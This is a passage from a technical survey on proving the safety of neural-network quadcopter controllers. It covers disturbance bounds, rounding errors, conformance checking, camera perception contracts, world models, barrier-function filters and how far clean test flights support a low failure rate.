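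The distance example shows how this leads to more "unknown" verdicts. The policy's command is again within 0.1 of −x, and the disturbance moves the drone by up to w in each control step. A precise tool computes a radius of 0.5r + 0.05 + w from a radius of r. Ordinary Taylor-model arithmetic also amplifies the remainder by half at each step. The table gives the computed radius after three control steps for a drone that starts within a metre of the goal, and the verdict if the goal region extends 0.5 metres to each side.

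| Largest disturbance per control step | Precise tool | Ordinary Taylor models |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.21 m, verified | 0.36 m, verified |
| 5 cm | 0.30 m, verified | 0.60 m, unknown |
| 10 cm | 0.39 m, verified | 0.84 m, unknown |
| 20 cm | 0.56 m, unknown | 1.31 m, unknown |

Certificate functions need extra room too. If the size of d is at most ε, a Lyapunov function V has to satisfy

∇V · f(x, κ(x)) + ε‖Gᵀ∇V‖ < 0,

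where the added term is the fastest that the disturbance can raise V. Take the drone in front of a wall from the previous section, with V = x² + xv + v². A gust that accelerates the drone by up to ε raises V at a rate of at most 2ε√V, so V still falls wherever it is greater than 4ε². The proof that the drone never touches the wall therefore holds for gusts of up to 0.67 metres per second squared. The proof that it settles within 10 centimetres of the hover point fails above 0.043, a limit about fifteen times lower. A certificate may thus still prove avoidance in a wind that is much too strong for its proof of arrival.

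Many proofs include no disturbance. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* lists several studies of neural Lyapunov functions that assume exact equations. In the 2026 competition described by Sasaki and colleagues, only one of the twelve benchmarks, a car, has a disturbance term in its equations of motion, and that term changes the acceleration by at most 0.0001. JuliaReach treats this disturbance as an unknown constant, so its analysis does not cover an error that varies during the drive.

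### Choosing the bound

If the disturbance set is too small, a correct proof may still not apply to the drone. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) simulates a quadcopter flying around obstacles with a controller whose model omits wind and drag. The controller bases its safety margin on an estimated bound for the disturbance. One estimation method gave lower bounds, which the true disturbance exceeded more often, and the drone hit an obstacle.

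Engineers can also ask how much disturbance a given flight tolerates. *DaDRA* (2021) tested this with a twelve-variable quadcopter flying a clover-leaf path near a cylindrical unsafe region, increasing the disturbance until the computed reachable set touched the region. *DaDRA* estimates reachable sets from data, so the disturbance limit it found is also an estimate.

A bound on wind speed is easier to compare with real conditions than a bound on force. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* considers a planar quadcopter in wind of up to 3 metres per second and calculates the wind's force from the drone's speed relative to the air. It assumes the wind always has the worst direction and strength for the drone, which has to reach a target within two seconds without touching the ground or tilting too far. Like other Hamilton-Jacobi results, this does not verify any particular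 policy.

### Changing mass and late commands in Verse

*Verification of L1 Adaptive Control using Verse Library* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied changing mass and delay on a realistic quadcopter model, but used a conventional controller with no neural network. The model has 18 variables, six more than QUAD's, because it describes the drone's orientation with the nine entries of a rotation matrix instead of three angles. This also avoids the troublesome tangent in QUAD's equations.

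The basic controller calculates thrust and torque from the errors in position, velocity and orientation. An adaptive part, L1 adaptive control, predicts the drone's motion and corrects for the difference between the prediction and the measured motion. Song and colleagues let the mass change rapidly within known limits and treated it as an extra state variable. In the computed sets, the drone followed its planned altitude more closely with the adaptive part than without it. Tracking remained reasonably good when commands arrived 60 milliseconds late, and gradually worsened as the delay increased to 120 milliseconds.

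These sets are guaranteed only probabilistically to contain the simulated drone's flights, because the tool, Verse, treats the drone as a black box and estimates from sampled flights how quickly neighbouring flights can separate. Song and colleagues leave controllers with learned components to future work. Adaptation might make proofs about learned policies easier as well, since it reduces the disturbance the policy has to handle, but the tool would then have to track the adaptive part's internal variables too.

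### Held commands and continuous feedback

Even if the equations of motion are exactly right, the result of verification can depend on whether the tool models a controller that holds each command constant between updates, as the competition's benchmarks specify, or one that updates commands continuously, as immrax does.

Verification tools reached opposite results for a pendulum whose controller issues a command every 0.05 seconds, depending on whether they assumed that each command is held until the next or that feedback is continuous. The pendulum's angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified this for held commands. With continuous feedback, immrax returned "falsified" because it found a run from one corner of the starting set that was still outside the range at 0.5 seconds. Each verdict is correct under its own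 assumption, but only the held-command result applies to a controller that works this way.

The "falsified" verdict listed for immrax on the attitude-control task is less certain, because the competition report's text describes the same task as verified.

Assuming continuous feedback can also make a dangerous policy look safe. Suppose a drone's velocity equals its command, and the policy commands −25x, where x is the distance from the goal in metres. With continuous feedback, the drone approaches the goal smoothly. If it holds each command for 0.1 seconds, it travels 2.5 times its distance from the goal and ends up 1.5 times as far away on the other side. After four control steps, a drone that started one metre away is about five metres away. At 500 commands per second, each command removes only 5% of the distance, and the drone moves almost as it would with continuous feedback.

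*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) comes closer to modelling held commands. It advances a six-variable quadcopter's continuous-feedback equations in steps of 0.1 seconds, the interval between commands, and keeps the command constant during each step. But it also keeps the velocity constant, which at a tilt of 0.1 radians leaves out about 5 millimetres of movement per step. A strict proof would have to include this movement in the disturbance set.

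### Rounded arithmetic on board

Most proofs treat the network's calculations as exact, but the drone's processor rounds its results. Small processors often use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary digits after the point. With eight such digits, cutting off the rest causes an error of up to 1/256, and these errors can build up over the thousands of multiplications in a network.

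Small rounding errors usually change a policy's commands only slightly if those commands vary smoothly with the state. But if the policy chooses among separate commands, as in Verisig's quadcopter proof, a tiny error near the boundary between two commands can make it choose the wrong one and tilt the drone the opposite way.

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) develops a remedy for rounding errors that can make a controller unsafe even though it was proved safe in exact arithmetic. Its simplest example is a robot that moves towards a wall and chooses its speed v once per second. If the robot is p metres from the wall, the rule v ≤ p is safe in exact arithmetic. But at the wall it must choose a speed of exactly zero, and any rounding error that makes the speed positive causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because the robot can't reverse and repeated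 errors can still move it forward until it hits the wall.

The remedy extends VerSAILLE, the method that transfers a proof about a control rule to a network. The engineer first checks whether the rule can tolerate errors of up to some size δ. The check is a game in which one player picks a permitted command and the other picks the worst error. The robot's original rule fails this check, but a rule that lets the robot reverse and requires p to be at least v + δ passes if the robot's top speed is high enough compared with δ.

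The engineer then verifies that the network's commands stay safe under the same errors. The tool Daisy generates fixed-point code with a rounding error of at most δ. In the robot example, the proof allowed an error of 0.25 metres per second, while ordinary 32-bit code had an error of about 0.000005. Daisy could therefore use 17 bits or fewer, which reduced the computing time from 68 processor cycles to 30.

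For adaptive cruise control, the game revealed a weakness in a rule that engineers had already proved safe. The rule relied on the car braking at exactly full strength, so a slight error could invalidate the proof. After Teuber and colleagues revised the rule, verifying a network with more than 12,000 parameters took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2.0 minutes in exact arithmetic. Generating the code took about an hour and a half. The method also worked for two networks used to advise pilots on avoiding another aircraft.

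QUAD's policy is smaller than the cruise-control network, so its size would probably not prevent code generation. But the whole method would still need a proved rule for quadcopters. Tools that compute flowpipes could use Daisy's error bound more directly, by adding it to each command as a disturbance.

### Computed sets compared with flights

Kaffa's thesis compared computed reachable sets for a quadcopter with recorded flights, but it did not verify a policy. The forward reachable sets contain the pitch angles and pitch rates that a drone starting from hover could reach within a short time under any sequence of commands. Kaffa estimated them by simulating random commands, mostly at the rotors' limits, and drawing a boundary around the resulting states.

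Including the rotors' lag reduced the area of the forward set at 0.1 seconds by about 85%. With the battery in the middle of the drone, pitch angles ranged from −124 to 118 degrees without lag, but only from −51 to 47 degrees with it. Leaving out the lag therefore makes this set too large, which is safe for a proof that the drone avoids something, but it also underestimates recovery time. Returning to hover from the states in the forward set took up to 0.7 seconds with lag, but only about 0.3 seconds without it. Neither result shows whether a proof about a particular policy still holds with lag, because lag delays the effect of each command and can move the drone out of its computed set in any direction.

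Kaffa then flew 142 fast pitching manoeuvres above a net, with the battery in five different positions. The drone pitched further and faster than the model predicted it could. At 0.1 seconds, the computed limits fell short of the measured pitch angles by an average of 44% when the nose went up and 27% when it went down. For pitch rates, they fell short by 27% and 28%.

The main cause was the lag itself. Kaffa had fitted the rotor model to flights in a mode that controls the drone's angle and changes the rotor speeds less abruptly. The test flights used a different mode, in which the time constants were less than half as large. The 85% figure comes from the slower model, so it probably overstates the effect of lag.

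After Kaffa fitted the time constants to the test flights, the average errors fell to between 12% and 15%, and most of the computed limits on pitch rate were too wide instead of too narrow. The thesis's abstract reports only this general overestimate. Kaffa used the same flights for fitting and testing, so this result is weak evidence for the corrected model. Even after the fitting, the computed limits on pitch rate were 15% to 22% too low with the battery in its forward position.

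### Conformance checking

Conformance checking compares recorded flights with a model's predictions. If the model predicts an altitude between 0.95 and 1.05 metres two seconds into a flight, and the drone is at 1.07 metres, the model does not cover that flight. Any proof based on the model may then not hold for the drone.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) distinguishes several levels of conformance. Under reachset conformance, every measurable state of the real drone at a given time lies in the model's reachable set for that time. Trace conformance is stricter and requires the model to be able to reproduce each recorded sequence as a whole. For example, if an unknown initial push in the model moves the drone one metre to the left or right, where it stays, the reachable set contains both positions at every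 later time. A recording in which the drone jumps from left to right is then compatible with reachset conformance but violates trace conformance. Reachset conformance is enough for a proof of collision avoidance to hold for the real drone, provided that it holds for all flights and the proof also covers the time between measurements.

Lützow and colleagues also use recordings to choose the disturbance set. They start from an ordinary model and specify which variables the disturbances and errors can affect. An optimiser then finds the smallest ranges for these disturbances and errors that make the model conform to every recorded run. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) uses an earlier version of this method on a quadcopter model with ground effect. The method correctly placed almost all the disturbance on the vertical velocity.

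No finite number of flights can prove that the model covers the next one. Lützow and colleagues give a statistical guarantee instead. If d is the number of adjustable ranges and n the number of recorded runs, the model covers a new run with an average probability of at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

For a pendulum with five ranges, 500 runs are enough to guarantee with over 99.9999% confidence that the model covers at least 95% of new runs. Raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 runs. Another test used a simulated planar quadcopter that was 5% heavier than its model. After 16 ranges were fitted to 100 half-second runs, the model covered about 95% of 100 new runs, while the formula guarantees only 84%. The data measured on real hardware came from an industrial robot arm.

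The guarantee also requires the recorded runs to come from the same conditions as later use. Recordings from a calm laboratory are weak evidence about flight in a windy street, and Kaffa's results show that even a change of control mode can matter. *Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) reports a similar problem on laboratory hardware. Disturbance sets fitted to a single run were too small, so the final sets combined three runs. They contained 96.4% of the states in a separate run for a target of 90%, 98.2% for 95%, and 98.2% for 99%. The last result is slightly below its target, but it would fit a single miss in about 55 measurements, which are too few to test a 99% target.

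### Flight tests of learned policies

Very few flight tests involve a verified neural policy, and the closest example has a statistical guarantee instead of a formal proof. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained a quadcopter policy on a gradually growing set of starting states. After each stage, they simulated random flights and used any failures for further training. If 459 random flights all succeed, for instance, one can be 99% confident that at most 1% of flights under the same conditions would fail.

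The region they checked in this way had 224 times the volume of one certified mathematically from a simplified model. For a state with twelve variables, that would make it about 57% wider in each variable. They then flew the policy on a real quadcopter, with and without strong disturbances, and report that it outperformed the established controllers they compared it with. They also found that policies with larger checked regions flew more reliably. The size of the region is therefore a useful indicator of reliability before a first flight, but the guarantee still depends on the simulator.

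Some of the quadcopter policies in *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) add a neural network's correction to the commands of a certified linear controller. The combined policy can issue commands that the linear controller never would, so it needs its own proof.

Flight tests of policies without formal proofs also show how far behaviour can change outside the simulator. *E2E-Fly* (2026) attributes the change to differences in aerodynamics, dynamics, delay and sensor noise, and tests policies in a second simulator before they fly. In a similar test, the policy in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) entered obstacles by up to 9.7 centimetres, and the paper suggests enlarging obstacles during training to allow for this. On a real drone, the policy reached all 12 of its goals but entered an obstacle region by up to 8 centimetres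 on one leg, an error that a 9.7-centimetre margin would have just covered.

A drone can also correct its model during flight. In *Neural Barriers* (2026), a 38-gram quadcopter flew in a fan-driven wind of 7.62 metres per second. A neural network learned the difference between the modelled and measured motion from about the last 60 seconds of flight, and a controller based on barrier functions used the network's predictions. This could reduce the disturbance that a proof has to allow for. However, the model then changes during the flight, so a proof completed beforehand would have to cover every correction the network might learn.

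## What if the drone flies by camera or meets obstacles unknown in advance?

Nearly all the proofs described so far assume that the policy receives the drone's state and that the obstacles' positions are known before the flight. Without either assumption, there seems to be no proof yet that a quadcopter both reaches its goal and avoids collisions. Existing guarantees for flight by camera depend on a measured error bound or a learned model of the camera. When the drone discovers obstacles in flight, onboard checks can prove that it never hits one, but not that it reaches its goal.

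### Why a camera breaks the standard method

A verification tool can bound the commands of a policy whose input is an image only if it has the set of images the camera could take from the current set of states. No equation gives that set, because an image depends on the drone's position and angle, the light, the weather and everything else in view.

Nobody can list the possible images either. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers. If a tool put an interval around each number, it would treat neighbouring pixels as independent. Almost every image in the resulting box would be speckled noise that no camera produces, and the policy might respond to that noise with any command.

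Image-processing networks are also much larger than the policies in earlier sections. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, note that passing sets through them takes a lot of computation and gives very loose bounds. They therefore bound only the smaller network that turns image features into commands, and use test images to estimate how much the features shift when the camera moves slightly. This gives a statistical limit on how far the commands can deviate. They tested the method on robots that handle objects, not on drones.

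The quadcopter proof with simulated lidar avoided these problems because, over flat ground, simple geometry gives the length of each ray.

Real cameras also deliver images late or not at all. In the 25 real flights of *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation*, 30.5% of the frames were dropped and the transmission delay varied. A proof would have to cover every period when the policy acts on old images.

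### Perception contracts

One solution is to leave the images out of the proof. Many drones use one component to estimate the drone's state from camera images and another to fly by that estimate. The proof can then rely on a perception contract, which limits how wrong the estimate may be. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares this to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. If the speedometer is never off by more than 5 miles per hour, a driver who keeps the reading at least 5 below the limit never speeds.

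Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, give an exact definition. Let o(x, e) be the estimate that the camera system produces in state x under conditions e, such as a certain amount of fog. A contract assigns a set of permitted estimates M(x) to each state and has to meet two requirements:

- Conformance: o(x, e) lies in M(x) for every state in a given region and all conditions in a given range.
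- Correctness: the closed loop is safe even if the controller receives any value from M(x) in place of the real estimate.

Ordinary reachability tools can check correctness because it involves no images. The contract has the same role as the set of estimation errors in the previous section, but the error it permits can change with the state.

This flexibility can determine whether a proof succeeds. In the earlier distance example, suppose the policy commands u = −x̂, where x̂ is the camera's estimate of the distance x. The estimate is off by at most 5 centimetres plus a tenth of the distance. If the drone is within r metres of the goal, it is within 0.55r + 0.025 metres after one control step, so it settles within 5.6 centimetres of the goal. A single error bound for all states would have to cover the 15-centimetre error possible at the starting distance of one metre, and with that bound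 we could prove only that the drone settles within 15 centimetres.

If fog makes the error grow as fast as the distance, the computed radius never shrinks and the proof fails. *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022) found a similar effect in simulated drones that keep formation by camera. The error bound grew faster with distance in foggier weather, and in heavy fog it was too large for the safety theorem to apply.

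### How good the contracts are

Conformance is the weak point, because nobody can test every image. Li and colleagues learn a contract from simulated images for which they know the true state. They fit one function to the typical estimate in each state, and another to the radius around it that contains a chosen share of the estimates. To be confident at level 1 − δ that the true share is at most ε below the measured one, they need

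n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. For a gap of 2% and 99% confidence, this is about 5,760. If the safety proof then fails, they split the starting set, remove the conditions under which the estimates are worst, and learn a new contract.

They applied the method to a quadcopter, modelled with twelve variables, that has to fly through a series of gates in a photorealistic simulator. The drone estimates its position and yaw from camera images, and a controller follows a planned path. After 23 rounds of refinement, the method found a range of fog and light levels, centred on clear and bright conditions, in which the computed sets stay inside a safe corridor through the gates. The starting set is tiny. The drone starts within a cube two centimetres wide, with each angle varying by about one degree and no initial velocity or rotation.

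The estimates were so sensitive that Li and colleagues required only 70% of them to satisfy the contract, although a proof of safety needs all of them to. In the end, 72.4% did. In 20 simulated flights under the approved conditions, 93.6% of the estimates satisfied it. If each estimate independently had that chance, all 50 estimates in a series would satisfy the contract only about 4% of the time, so the theorem would cover almost no complete flight. All 20 flights still stayed inside the computed sets, probably because the violations were small or brief.

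In a second case, in which an aircraft lands by camera, 92.4% of the estimates satisfied the contract. One of 30 simulated landings left the computed sets but was still safe.

The method was better at separating good conditions from bad ones. Outside the approved range of fog and light, 19 of 20 quadcopter flights left the corridor. For the aircraft, the method ruled out some conditions with normal daylight, in which glare from a low sun hid the runway markings. Even without a complete proof, an engineer could use such results to decide when a drone may fly.

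A contract also has to cover errors that do not come from the images. In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023), a real quadcopter had to land on a pad that it located by a printed marker. The main source of error was that the camera was not synchronised with the motion-capture system tracking the drone.

### Designing the controller around the camera's error

Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, use an error bound to design a controller instead of checking a finished policy. A pretrained vision network extracts features from each image, and a small learned network condenses them into a few numbers that should equal a linear function of the state. A polynomial b(x) bounds the remaining error in each state x. An optimiser then chooses a path and a rule for correcting deviations from it, leaving enough clearance for any error within the bound.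 The path may detour through places where this error is smaller.

In simulation, a ten-variable quadcopter with an onboard camera reached its target in all 750 flights without violating a constraint. A simpler method that planned as if the camera were perfect also succeeded every time, so the task was too easy to show what the error bound contributes. A third method, which looked for better views but kept no safety margin, succeeded in only 29% of flights.

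The guarantee holds only if b(x) is large enough everywhere. Leeman and colleagues fit b(x) to sampled images, allow it to be too small for some outliers, and consider it most reliable near the calibration data. In a similar test with a simulated car, 1.6% of the runs violated a constraint. The theorem rules out violations when its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption must have failed in those runs.

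### Learned world models

The other main approach represents the camera in the proof with a neural network, called a world model, that generates the image from the state. Verification tools can bound the world model's outputs like those of any other network, so they can analyze the world model, the policy and the vehicle's motion as a closed loop that starts and ends with the state.

Earlier work used image generators that take random numbers as an additional input, so they can produce different images for the same state. These numbers have no physical meaning, so it is unclear what range a proof should cover, and a wide range makes the bounds loose. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the random input, so each state has exactly one image. Training gives more weight to the pixels that affect the policy's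 command and penalises differences between the commands for real and generated images. The resulting bounds on how well the system meets its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a random input.

Assuming one image per state leaves out changes in light and weather. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds these changes as inputs with a physical meaning, such as the lighting. Each input can take any value in a stated range at every control step, so the proof covers a known set of conditions.

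Neither paper includes a quadcopter. The table shows the share of each starting set for which the tools either proved the requirement or found a violation.

| Study | System | State variables | Control steps | Decided | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Underpowered car on a hill | 2 | 20 | 99% | 400 s on a CPU |
| Geng and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 20 | 96% | 400 s on a CPU |
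| Geng and colleagues | Pole on a cart | 4 | 20 | 92% | 800 s on a CPU |
| Geng and colleagues | Braking car | 4 | 20 | 44% | 800 s on a CPU |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Braking car, greyscale camera | 2 | 238 | 100% | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Braking car, colour camera | 2 | 238 | 82% | 550 GPU-hours |

Geng and colleagues attribute 67 to 78% of the overestimation to the bounds on images and commands, and the rest to the motion. For the pole on a cart, the share from these bounds rose from 36% to 96% when the starting box became ten times as wide in each direction. Splitting the box into smaller ones therefore helps, but how much depends on which variable the tool splits. Geng and colleagues split a box along the variable that changes the policy's commands most over the whole run, which reduced the undecided part for the pole from 22% to 8%.

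In the greyscale braking problem, Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting set into 10,000 cells. They proved 6,536 safe and found a collision in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells undecided. Most of the collisions were unavoidable under any policy, because the car in this model can brake at no more than 7.9 metres per second squared, which is too little to stop in time from about 32% of the starting set.

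### What a proof about a world model assumes

Both papers state that their guarantees hold only for the loop that contains the world model. For a guarantee to hold with the real camera, the policy must respond to real images almost as it does to generated ones, in every state and condition the proof covers. Geng and colleagues found that, over 20 control steps, runs with generated images deviated from runs with real ones by an average of less than 1% of each variable's range for three of the systems, and by 4.5% for the braking car. A proof would need the largest possible difference instead of the average, which one could add to the model as a disturbance. Finding that maximum is as hard as proving that a perception contract holds.

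The most complete result uses the least realistic images. Akinwande and colleagues decided the whole greyscale problem with an older image generator, which reproduces the average brightness of a scene but loses its structure. It scores 0.45 on a scale where 1 means identical images. The world model for the colour camera scores 0.82, but 18% of its cells are still undecided, nearly all because the tool has not processed them yet. The team estimates that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. The "real" images in this study come from a driving simulator.

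More accurate perception can also be harder to verify. In ten GPU-hours, the tool verified 120 cells with a small convolutional network whose distance estimates were off by 0.38 metres on average, but only ten cells with a larger attention-based network whose average error was 0.17 metres.

A quadcopter would be much harder to verify than any of these systems. The view from a drone depends on six state variables, three for position and three for orientation, while the image in both studies depends on at most two. With 100 divisions per variable, as in the braking problem, six variables would produce a trillion cells.

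### One barrier function for many maps

Even a drone that knows its own state exactly may meet obstacles that were unknown at the time of the proof. For this case, *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* trains a barrier function h on the drone's state relative to one obstacle, then applies it separately to each obstacle on a new map. The function is positive where the drone is safe and negative inside the obstacle.

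A safety filter uses h during the flight. At every control step it takes the intended command and finds the closest one for which

ḣᵢ ≥ −γhᵢ

for every obstacle i, where γ is a positive constant. The nearer hᵢ is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. Suppose a drone can set its speed directly, and h is its distance from a wall minus a margin of 0.4 metres. With γ = 0.6, a drone two metres from the wall may approach it at up to 0.96 metres per second. If the policy commands 1.5, the filter reduces this to 0.96.

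The paper proves that if h is valid for one obstacle, it is valid for every obstacle of a permitted size, wherever the obstacle stands. This result requires relative coordinates that contain enough information to predict how they will change, or a proof that allows for the missing information. For example, a drone that rises towards an obstacle can brake only by cutting its thrust, so it slows at no more than 9.81 metres per second squared. A drone that descends towards an obstacle can brake with its full thrust, which may stop it much faster. Coordinates that omit the obstacle's direction do not distinguish these cases. In a test with a planar aircraft that approached obstacles from below, a barrier trained on such coordinates led to collisions from 16 of 65 starts where braking alone could have prevented one. Including the direction reduced the number of collisions to 5.

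The theorem applies to a function that meets its conditions exactly, so the paper checks how well the trained networks meet them on three systems. For a point that moves in a plane and controls its own acceleration, CROWN proved the main condition on 99.6% of randomly chosen small boxes of states. For the planar aircraft, it did so on 97.2%. These proofs are rigorous for each box but don't cover the whole region. For the twelve-variable quadcopter, the paper tests the condition at individual sampled states instead of proving it over boxes. The condition held at 99.98% of the sampled states in general and 99.1% at hover.

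The flight tests were simulations on 24 maps used during the controller's development and 24 held-out maps. Each map has one to four spherical obstacles and 12 starting points, so each set has 288 flights. Before issuing a command, the "one-step" version of the controller simulates it for one control step. The "braking" version also simulates 1.3 seconds of braking after that step. If h becomes negative for any obstacle during this simulation, the controller looks for another command or brakes.

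| System | Collisions, 24 maps | Reached goal, 24 maps | Collisions, held-out maps | Reached goal, held-out maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in a plane | 0 | 96.9% | 0 | 97.9% |
| Planar aircraft | 0 | 97.2% | 0 | 97.6% |
| Quadcopter, one-step check | 0 | 99.3% | 0 | 99.0% |
| Quadcopter, braking check | 0 | 99.7% | 0 | 97.2% |

Zero collisions in 288 flights implies, with 95% confidence, a collision rate below about 1%. The result also depends on the simulated check, which is unproven. Quadcopters hit an obstacle in 5 of 576 flights with the barrier but no check, and in 10 to 23 of 288 flights with the check but no barrier.

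For a quadcopter that starts at rest, a simple hand-designed barrier did at least as well as the learned one. With this barrier and the braking check, the drone also had no collisions on the held-out maps and reached its goal in 99.3% of flights. The learned barrier was better at recognising which fast approaches are safe. Of 288 flights that began at speed towards an obstacle, it classified 48 as safe, compared with 27 for the hand-designed barrier, and none of these ended in a collision.

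### An obstacle that moves on its own

The barrier above applies only to obstacles that stay still. An intruder that can fly at 10 metres per second in any direction could be anywhere within 30 metres of its starting point after three seconds. No fixed plan can stay clear of all those positions for long, so the drone has to react, and a proof has to show that it always reacts in time.

Genin, Papusha and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory studied this with a simplified game in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*. Two aircraft fly towards each other at equal, constant horizontal speed, and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every time step. One, the intruder, tries to cause a collision. The other, controlled by a learned policy with two layers of 16 neurons, tries to avoid one without changing altitude more than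 necessary. It can accelerate a third harder than the intruder.

The proof sorts states into three groups. In the first, the aircraft will still be able to avoid the intruder at the next time step, whatever it does now. In the second, the critical states, this is true only if it chooses correctly now. In the third, it can no longer be sure of escaping. No action leads directly from the first group to the third, so a policy that chooses correctly in every critical state never enters the third. The tool therefore only has to check the network in critical states, and only for one time step.

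Genin and colleagues divided the game's three variables (relative altitude, relative vertical velocity and time until the aircraft meet) into 23.2 million cubes, of which only 185,000, or 0.8%, were critical. An SMT solver proved the policy safe in 21,400 of the critical cubes, and more than 90% of the other critical cubes contained a counterexample. The method thus showed that the policy was unsafe against an intruder that makes the best possible moves. Ordinary tests could easily miss this, since only 9.9% of randomly sampled encounters entered a critical cube.

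Finding the critical states for a quadcopter would itself be a large problem, because it would need a calculation like Hamilton-Jacobi reachability in the quadcopter's twelve variables plus the intruder's.

### Checks made in flight

The same idea can protect an aircraft whose policy has not been proved safe. *Verification of Safety in Artificial Intelligence and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kouskoulas, Genin and colleagues, 2021) describes a fallback controller, already proved safe, that takes over whenever the aircraft reaches a critical state. The policy is in control only when a collision would still be avoidable after its next action.

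A drone that discovers obstacles as it flies can use reachable sets in a similar way, recomputing them on board at every control step:

1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The filter encloses all positions the drone could reach if it follows this command and then a backup manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover.
3. If the enclosure avoids every known obstacle and all space the sensors have not yet seen, the drone follows the command. Otherwise it carries out the backup manoeuvre that passed the check one step earlier.

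If the drone starts in a state from which the backup manoeuvre is safe, it always has a safe manoeuvre available, so it never collides, however long the flight. The enclosure doesn't require bounds on the neural network, because the policy's command is a known set of numbers when the check begins, and the backup controller can be a conventional one. This matters because even CORA's proof for QUAD took much longer than the flight, which is too slow for use on board.

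*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Potok, 2018) describes an early filter of this kind for a simulated fire-fighting quadcopter modeled with nine variables. A learned planner chose where to fly next, and the filter used reachable sets to reject unsafe choices. Like SceneChecker, the filter could take a reachable set computed for one location and reuse it at another.

The guarantee holds only if the drone stays within the disturbance set and the sensors detect every obstacle within a known range. If a camera locates the obstacles, the filter must also enlarge them by the camera's largest error, which brings back the problem of perception contracts. The guarantee also assumes that hovering is safe. This is reasonable among fixed obstacles while the battery lasts, but an intruder can hit a hovering drone.

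The sensor's range limits how fast the drone can safely fly. A drone that can brake at 5.7 metres per second squared and needs 0.1 seconds to react must fly no faster than 7 metres per second to stop before an obstacle it first detects five metres away. With a range of ten metres, it could fly at about 10 metres per second. At a racing speed of 22 metres per second, it would need a range of about 45 metres.

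The filter does not guarantee that the drone reaches its goal. If a wide wall separates the drone from its goal and the policy always flies straight towards the goal, the filter stops the drone in front of the wall. A policy without memory then proposes the same command at every step, and the drone hovers there until its battery runs low. Kouskoulas and colleagues warn that the two controllers can interfere with each other and hold up progress, which is one reason their laboratory also tried to verify the network directly. A more cautious check can also prevent some flights from reaching the goal. In tests of the transferable barrier on held-out maps, adding the braking simulation reduced the share of quadcopter flights that reached the goal from 99.0% to 97.2%.

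Potok reduced this conflict by using the filter during training as well. The planner lost a large part of its reward each time the filter rejected its choice, so it learned routes that the filter allowed. This training makes the drone more likely to reach its goal, but a proof would have to cover every intervention by the filter on unseen maps.

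## How much assurance does such a proof give?

A proof shows that no flight in the model fails, while a run of successful test flights shows that the real drone rarely fails under the conditions tested. Comparing the two requires estimating the drone's failure rate from the test flights and judging how far to trust the model.

### What clean test flights show

Suppose every flight fails with the same probability p, whatever happened in the others. The chance that N flights all succeed is then (1 − p)^N. If a given failure rate would make such a clean record less than 5% likely, engineers can rule that rate out with 95% confidence. The highest rate they can't rule out is

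p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N),

or about 3/N.

| Clean flights | Failure rate, 95% upper bound | Flying time at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | 25 minutes |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 4.2 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 174 days |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 475 years |

If a drone completes 3,000 test flights without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 flights. A single crash in those 3,000 flights would raise that upper bound to about 1 in 630.

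*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles safely, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. "Probably" is fairly weak here, because a car with exactly that failure rate would still complete a million miles without a failure 37% of the time. For 95% confidence, the car would have to drive three million miles without a failure.

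Dalrymple and colleagues add that the conclusion holds only while conditions stay the same. If human drivers get used to self-driving cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the old record no longer applies.

The bound is also an average over the starting states in the test. A policy that fails in 1 of 1,000 random flights may fail every time from one corner of the starting set, and an operator who always launches from that corner would see every flight fail.

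### What a proof adds

A proof covers every start in its set. Suppose a policy crashes from one ten-thousandth of the starting set. A test of 3,000 random flights would include no crash 74% of the time, but a sound tool could never return "verified" for this policy on the whole set.

How much a proof adds to simulation depends on how the starting state is chosen. Ten million simulated flights from random starts without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1 in 3 million. If real starts follow the same distribution, a proof on the same model adds little, since errors in the model probably matter more than the remaining risk. But if an intruder is trying to cause a collision, otherwise rare failures should be expected, and the average failure rate over random flights doesn't measure that risk.

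Unlike simulation and proof, real test flights check the model as well as the policy. Rotor lag, drag, late commands and sensor errors all affect the result, even if the model omits them.

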